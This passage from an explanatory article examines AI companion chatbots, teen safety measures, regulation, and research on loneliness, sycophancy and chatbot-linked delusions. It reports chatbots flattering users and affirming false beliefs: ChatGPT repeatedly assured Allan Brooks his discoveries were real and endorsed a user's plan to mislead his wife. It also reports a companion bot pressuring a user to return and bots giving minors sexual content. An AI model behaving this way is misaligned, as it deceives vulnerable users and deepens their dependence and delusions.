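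The FTC was conducting a study, however, and had not accused anyone of breaking the law. It said the legal power it used covers studies without "a specific law enforcement purpose". Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also spoke of keeping the United States ahead in an "exciting industry". OpenAI and Character.AI promised to cooperate and listed their safeguards. Meta would not discuss the inquiry but said it was limiting teenagers to a small group of its AI characters, such as those that help with homework.

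Senate Republicans were also pressing the companies. Josh Hawley demanded documents on chatbot policies by 17 October, after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had declined to testify, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, from Hawley's office. Nearly all these demands were about minors. An exception is a letter in which the Democrats Mark Kelly and Kirsten Gillibrand asked nine companies how they protect older adults, disabled people and people in crisis, according to *Kelly, Gillibrand Press AI Companies to Strengthen Protections for Seniors*, from Kelly's office.

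### Parental controls and the ban on teenage chat

OpenAI released parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Once a teenager accepts a parent's invitation to link accounts, ChatGPT reduces graphic content and romantic, sexual or violent role-play. The parent can set quiet hours and turn off voice, memory or image generation. If OpenAI's software detects signs that the teenager may be considering self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case. If the team sees acute distress, it contacts the parent by email, text and phone alert, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). OpenAI admitted that its guardrails are "not foolproof" and that it would sometimes raise false alarms.

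The alert is the most valuable of these measures because it brings in another person. ChatGPT showed Adam Raine helpline messages and then continued the conversation, whereas a reviewer could have called his parents. But Adam would first have had to accept their invitation to link accounts. According to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025), teenagers can also unlink their accounts at any time, though their parents are notified, and parents cannot read the chats. The last limit is easier to justify than the others because it protects teenagers who have good reason to keep something from a parent.

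Character.AI went much further on 29 October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. According to Lisa Eadicicco's CNN report *After a wave of lawsuits, Character.AI will no longer let teens chat*, they could chat for up to two hours a day until then, and could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters afterwards. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that about 10% of the platform's 20 million users would leave the app as a result.

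The company's explanation for the ban weakens its earlier defence. The company had spent a year improving content controls, but it now said that regulators and others had raised questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This conceded that the conversation itself might be the problem. Anand called the ban a "bold step forward". Mandi Furniss, a Texas mother who is suing the company over her autistic son, thought it came too late, according to Good Morning America's *AI chatbot dangers* (2025).

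The ban itself also carried a risk. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported a warning from Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, that teenagers who lost a companion too quickly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide. Her fear was reasonable, given that "Nina", the New York girl, attempted suicide soon after losing access to the app. Halpern's warning supports withdrawing access gradually, but Character.AI allowed less than four weeks.

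### New laws and a ChatGPT for teenagers

The day before Character.AI's announcement, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed a federal ban on companion chatbots for minors. California had passed a milder law earlier that month, which requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI and gives minors some extra protection. By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that legislators are copying measures that failed on social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. She prefers better parental controls and narrow rules against documented harms.

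Her worry about cutting children off from useful tools is fair, particularly for a general assistant like ChatGPT. But parental controls are a poor substitute for an age limit in the cases Duffy reported, where parents often did not know what their children were using or how.

OpenAI tries to address that problem by estimating which users are children. Since January 2026 it has used a model that estimates age from signals such as the account's age, when the user is active and the user's stated age. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings, and an adult can correct a mistake by submitting a selfie to an identity-checking service, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The company gave no error rate. Corrections are also likely to come only from adults, because a 15-year-old whom the model classifies as an adult has little reason to report the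 error.

In August 2026 OpenAI began placing users it believes to be under 18 in a separate version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that this version reminds teenagers to take breaks and that parents with linked accounts can also receive alerts related to eating disorders. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI had therefore turned the worry from its 2024 system card into a rule. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had by then called emotional overreliance a "really common thing" among young people. Yet OpenAI's list of subjects for its new under-18 safety tests included self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content, but not dependence.

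Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that wants minors kept off companion apps, tested ChatGPT for Teens that autumn and found that most of the safeguards failed. *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the chatbot talked to teenagers like a friend and that parents received no alerts when users discussed self-harm and suicide. The group rated the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI promises alerts only in "limited high-risk situations", so some of the missing alerts may reflect its policy rather than a software fault. The result is still hard to attribute to hostility toward OpenAI, because the group had advised the company on its parental controls a year earlier and called them "a good starting point".

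## What experts say about dependence, flattery and delusions

OpenAI says ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in teenagers, on the assumption that such dependence harms them. Communication researcher Liesel Sharabi told Duffy in 2024 that she had a slightly different worry, that some people were becoming closely attached to a product that kept changing and might not last.

### Loneliness and heavy use

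Sharabi's point was that attached users are vulnerable to a company's decisions about its product, not that companions make people lonelier. Later events support her. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. Users can suffer this kind of loss even if the companion was doing them good.

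Duffy interviewed Sharabi again for a podcast episode on dating in February 2025. Sharabi discussed how AI is changing dating apps and the people who use them, according to CNN. The other guest was Grace Clarke, a marketing professional who had used AI in her own dating life. AI used for dating is supposed to help someone meet another person, whereas Lisa Li's "Dan" had taken the other person's place. Both uses exist, so the disagreement about loneliness is about which effect is larger, and for whom.

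Duffy's August 2024 article ended with OpenAI's plan to keep studying "emotional reliance". In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the company's first study of ChatGPT's effect on emotional well-being to the voice mode Duffy had written about. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the results as two parallel studies in March 2025.

In one study, Jason Phang of OpenAI and colleagues examined about 3 million English-language voice conversations that 6,000 heavy users had over three months, according to *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*. Software based on language models sorted the conversations by signs of loneliness or dependence, such as pet names. Automated sorting makes a study of this size possible, but it can easily misclassify a joke as affection. And because the researchers picked heavy users, the sample can't show how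 common attachment is among everyone else.

In the other, Cathy Mengying Fang of MIT and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which about 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers found that people who used it more each day tended to report "higher loneliness, dependence, and problematic use, and lower socialization". Fortune (2025) opened its report on the studies by suggesting that ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier.

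Talking to ChatGPT more may make people lonelier, or loneliness may lead people to talk to it more. Something else may also cause both. For example, a person who has just moved to a new city may have few friends nearby and a lot of empty evenings. All three explanations predict the same correlation between loneliness and ChatGPT use.

The researchers randomly assigned people to text or to one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation, but they let each participant decide how long to talk, which is the factor that matters most here. The trial is therefore not much better than a survey for measuring the effect of heavy use. Everyone in it also used ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether they ended up lonelier than they would have been without a chatbot.

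The trial is more informative about voice, which the researchers did assign at random. Compared with text, the voices at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among the heaviest users. This is some evidence against the worry in Duffy's 2024 article, where the lifelike voice was the main reason to expect dependence. Voice mode may still be a problem for heavy users, who are the users of most concern.

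A better test of Avi Schiffmann's claims for his Friend pendant would give an AI companion to half of a group of people who have nobody to confide in, and follow the whole group for much longer than a month. Until someone runs that test, heavy use is a reasonable warning sign whatever its cause. A company can see who talks to its chatbot for hours a day, and it can suggest that they call a friend without knowing whether the chatbot made them lonely.

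### How training can reward flattery

Duffy reported the Raines' accusation that ChatGPT validated whatever their son said. Her podcast has covered the subject less, and none of CNN's episode descriptions up to May 2026 mentions sycophancy or AI psychosis. CNN's long September 2025 report on chatbots and delusions was by her colleague Hadas Gold.

In *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*, Gold quotes MIT professor Dylan Hadfield-Menell as saying that developers train chatbots "to give responses that people judge to be good". In the usual method, a model produces several answers to a question and people pick the one they prefer. The developer uses those choices to build a scoring system, then adjusts the model until its answers score higher. If people prefer answers that agree with them, even slightly and only some of the time, those answers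 will score higher and the model will drift toward agreement, even if nobody asks for flattery.

Companies can also collect approval from ordinary users through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users' ideas almost regardless of merit, then withdrew it within days. The company said it had added a training signal based on those buttons, and that this had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. Some of its testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because it did well in the standard tests and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had not tested specifically for sycophancy before the release.

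Users liked the update, which is awkward because it means a company can measure satisfaction correctly and still make its product worse for them. A user who feels understood presses the thumbs-up button, but that rating doesn't measure whether the advice was any good.

The update probably exaggerated a tendency that ChatGPT had before it and kept afterwards. In March, the month before the update, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. The two men in Gold's article lost touch with reality in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

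Chatbots can also be instructed to disagree with users. On 15 April 2025, ten days before OpenAI released the update, Duffy's podcast repeated its interview with Thomas Costello about chatbots and conspiracy theories. Costello and his colleagues had instructed a chatbot to argue against each participant's belief, and some participants changed their minds. Much the same technology can weaken or strengthen a false belief, depending on what its makers instruct it to do and what they reward.

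### Delusions and existing illness

Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, began a conversation with ChatGPT with his son's question about pi. Over about three weeks, ChatGPT convinced him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics, and then that he had found a cybersecurity flaw so serious that he had to warn the authorities. He hardly slept. Gold reports that Brooks asked ChatGPT several times for what he calls "reality checks", and each time it assured him that the discovery was real.

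Brooks gave up the belief after he showed the work to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which had not been part of the earlier conversation. When he confronted ChatGPT with Gemini's assessment, it eventually wrote that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight because it became a feedback loop". This statement is poor evidence of what went wrong, because Brooks was by then accusing ChatGPT of misleading him and it was again agreeing with him.

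The other man, whom Gold calls James, works in technology in upstate New York. He came to think that ChatGPT was conscious and spent nearly $1,000 on a computer where he could set it free. He believed this partly because it remembered their earlier chats without prompting, and he didn't know that OpenAI had expanded its memory. The chatbot also endorsed his plan to tell his wife that he was building something like an Alexa. James stopped believing that ChatGPT was conscious when he recognized himself in a newspaper article about Brooks.

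Both men say they had no history of psychosis or delusions, although James was taking a low dose of an antidepressant. If they are right, existing psychotic illness cannot explain every case, but people can be vulnerable without knowing it. Brooks's lack of sleep also makes his case harder to interpret, since it could have resulted from the delusion and also made it worse.

Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, told CNN in August 2025 that he had admitted 12 patients whose psychosis was made worse partly by talking to chatbots. He described a lonely person who turns to ChatGPT for validation and, with nobody else involved, gets caught in a loop where "the delusions that they're having might actually get stronger and stronger". In this account, the chatbot strengthens a delusion but may not have started it. Other experts told Gold that many cases involved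 earlier mental health problems or circumstances such as drug use.

Twelve patients are enough to take the problem seriously, but they don't show how common it is. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Out of some 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

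These are large numbers of people in trouble, but they don't show how many ChatGPT harmed, because in any group of 800 million, many would be psychotic or suicidal in a given week even if chatbots had never existed. OpenAI also made the estimates itself, outsiders can't inspect the conversations, and the company warned that such rare events are hard to detect. The figures are best read as a measure of how often people talk to ChatGPT in situations where flattery could be dangerous.

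Maggie Harrison Dupré, a journalist who has investigated many of these cases, said on Maximum Fun's *Depresh Mode* (2025) that mental health professionals increasingly use the term "AI psychosis". She described crises of delusion and mania that only sometimes become full-blown psychosis. Some psychiatrists object to the term for that reason. Psychosis can also include hallucinations and disordered thinking, while the reported cases mostly feature delusions alone. Even "delusion" doesn't quite fit Brooks and James, because clinicians usually mean a belief that persists despite contrary evidence, and both men gave up their beliefs when they encountered such evidence.

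The name also affects who gets the blame. "AI psychosis" suggests that the chatbot causes the illness, while "psychosis" alone makes it easy to ignore what the chatbot wrote. The evidence best fits a middle position, that sycophancy can strengthen and prolong a delusion and that vulnerable people are probably most at risk. It is much less clear how often a chatbot can start a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Brooks, who now helps run a support group called the Human Line Project, considers the companies reckless in either case because they are using the public "as a test net".

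Hadfield-Menell told Gold that companies could remind users how long they had been talking and make sure chatbots respond properly to distress, but that "there's only so much you can do when designing these systems". OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would send conversations showing acute distress to its reasoning models, which it says apply safety rules more consistently. This would probably help someone in Brooks's position more than a reminder to take a break, because he had been asking for a second opinion all along.

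### Keeping minors off companion apps

Duffy reported in April 2025 that the advocacy group Common Sense Media said nobody under 18 should use companion apps. Its testers worked with Stanford University researchers, posing as teenagers on Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, and found that the chatbots readily produced sexual content and dangerous advice. Replika and Nomi replied that their apps were for adults only, and Character.AI pointed to its recent safety measures for young users.

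Replika's and Nomi's own rules already excluded minors, so the companies were not really disputing the recommendation. Their difficulty is enforcement, as it was for Character.AI when B.R. downloaded its app at age nine.

On KQED's *Close All Tabs*, the journalist Morgan Sung described a similar experience with a chatbot that played Jacob Black, a character from the *Twilight* novels. When she stopped replying, it sent her several messages to draw her back, like "a clingy, jealous friend". This was a small test by one adult, but it is directly relevant to dependence because the chatbot was making it harder to leave.

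ParentsTogether Action (2025), a family advocacy group, reported a harmful interaction every five minutes in its tests of Character.AI and judged the platform unsafe for under-18s. The harms included emotional manipulation, sexual exploitation and violence. The rate is hard to apply to ordinary use, because testers looking for harmful responses will find them faster than a teenager who wants to chat about a favorite show. But such tests do show that the safeguards fail under fairly simple pressure, which a curious 14-year-old can also apply.

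Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, told the Senate on behalf of Common Sense Media that platforms' terms of service create "significant legal uncertainty" for independent safety testing. Companies that doubt the tests could help by giving researchers clear permission to run more.

The Senate heard little in favor of chatbots at its September 2025 hearing. The witnesses were Torney, Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association, and three parents, according to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025). None worked for a chatbot company or was a teenager who used chatbots.

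Young people's reasons for using chatbots make a ban look more harmful. About 20% of 13- to 22-year-olds were seeking mental health advice from AI in 2026, according to Hopelab, which studies young people's well-being. They told researchers that AI could feel more available and less judgmental than people, and that human support wasn't always there when they needed it. Some also thought AI gave them better or more concrete advice. A ban would do nothing about the shortage of human help. In RAND's *Youth Are Using Chatbots as Therapists. What Are the Risks?* (2026), researcher Ryan McBain discusses how to make the tools safer for people who turn to them, sometimes in a crisis.

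But that argument works better for a general assistant than for a companion app. A teenager who asks ChatGPT how to cope with a panic attack can get an answer and leave. A companion that plays a jealous boyfriend gives the teenager a reason to keep chatting and offers little that a safer product couldn't. So the case for keeping minors off companion apps is fairly strong even without proof of lasting harm, while the evidence for keeping teenagers off chatbots altogether is much weaker. In practice, a general assistant can also become a companion, as Li showed when she got ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend by asking it to.

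In January 2026, Duffy interviewed Julie Scelfo, a former reporter who founded the nonprofit Mothers Against Media Addiction. The chapter list from CNN (2026) shows that Duffy asked why teenagers are especially susceptible and what makes chatbots so engaging. She also asked about the argument that chatbots help people work through their thoughts, and whether Scelfo worried about her own children being left behind. They spent a little over two minutes on policy and federal oversight, and a little over four on what parents should do at home.

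That emphasis suits a show that promises practical help, though it leaves much of the work to families. Experts in OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025) gave parents similar responsibilities. Jason Nagata, a pediatrician, wanted children to learn that a chatbot's answer is "not the final say" and to check it against other sources. This advice is good for homework and perhaps even better for delusions, since checking with an outside source finally helped Brooks. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi suggested that children who use chatbots have their own accounts instead of chatting anonymously, because parental controls depend on those accounts.
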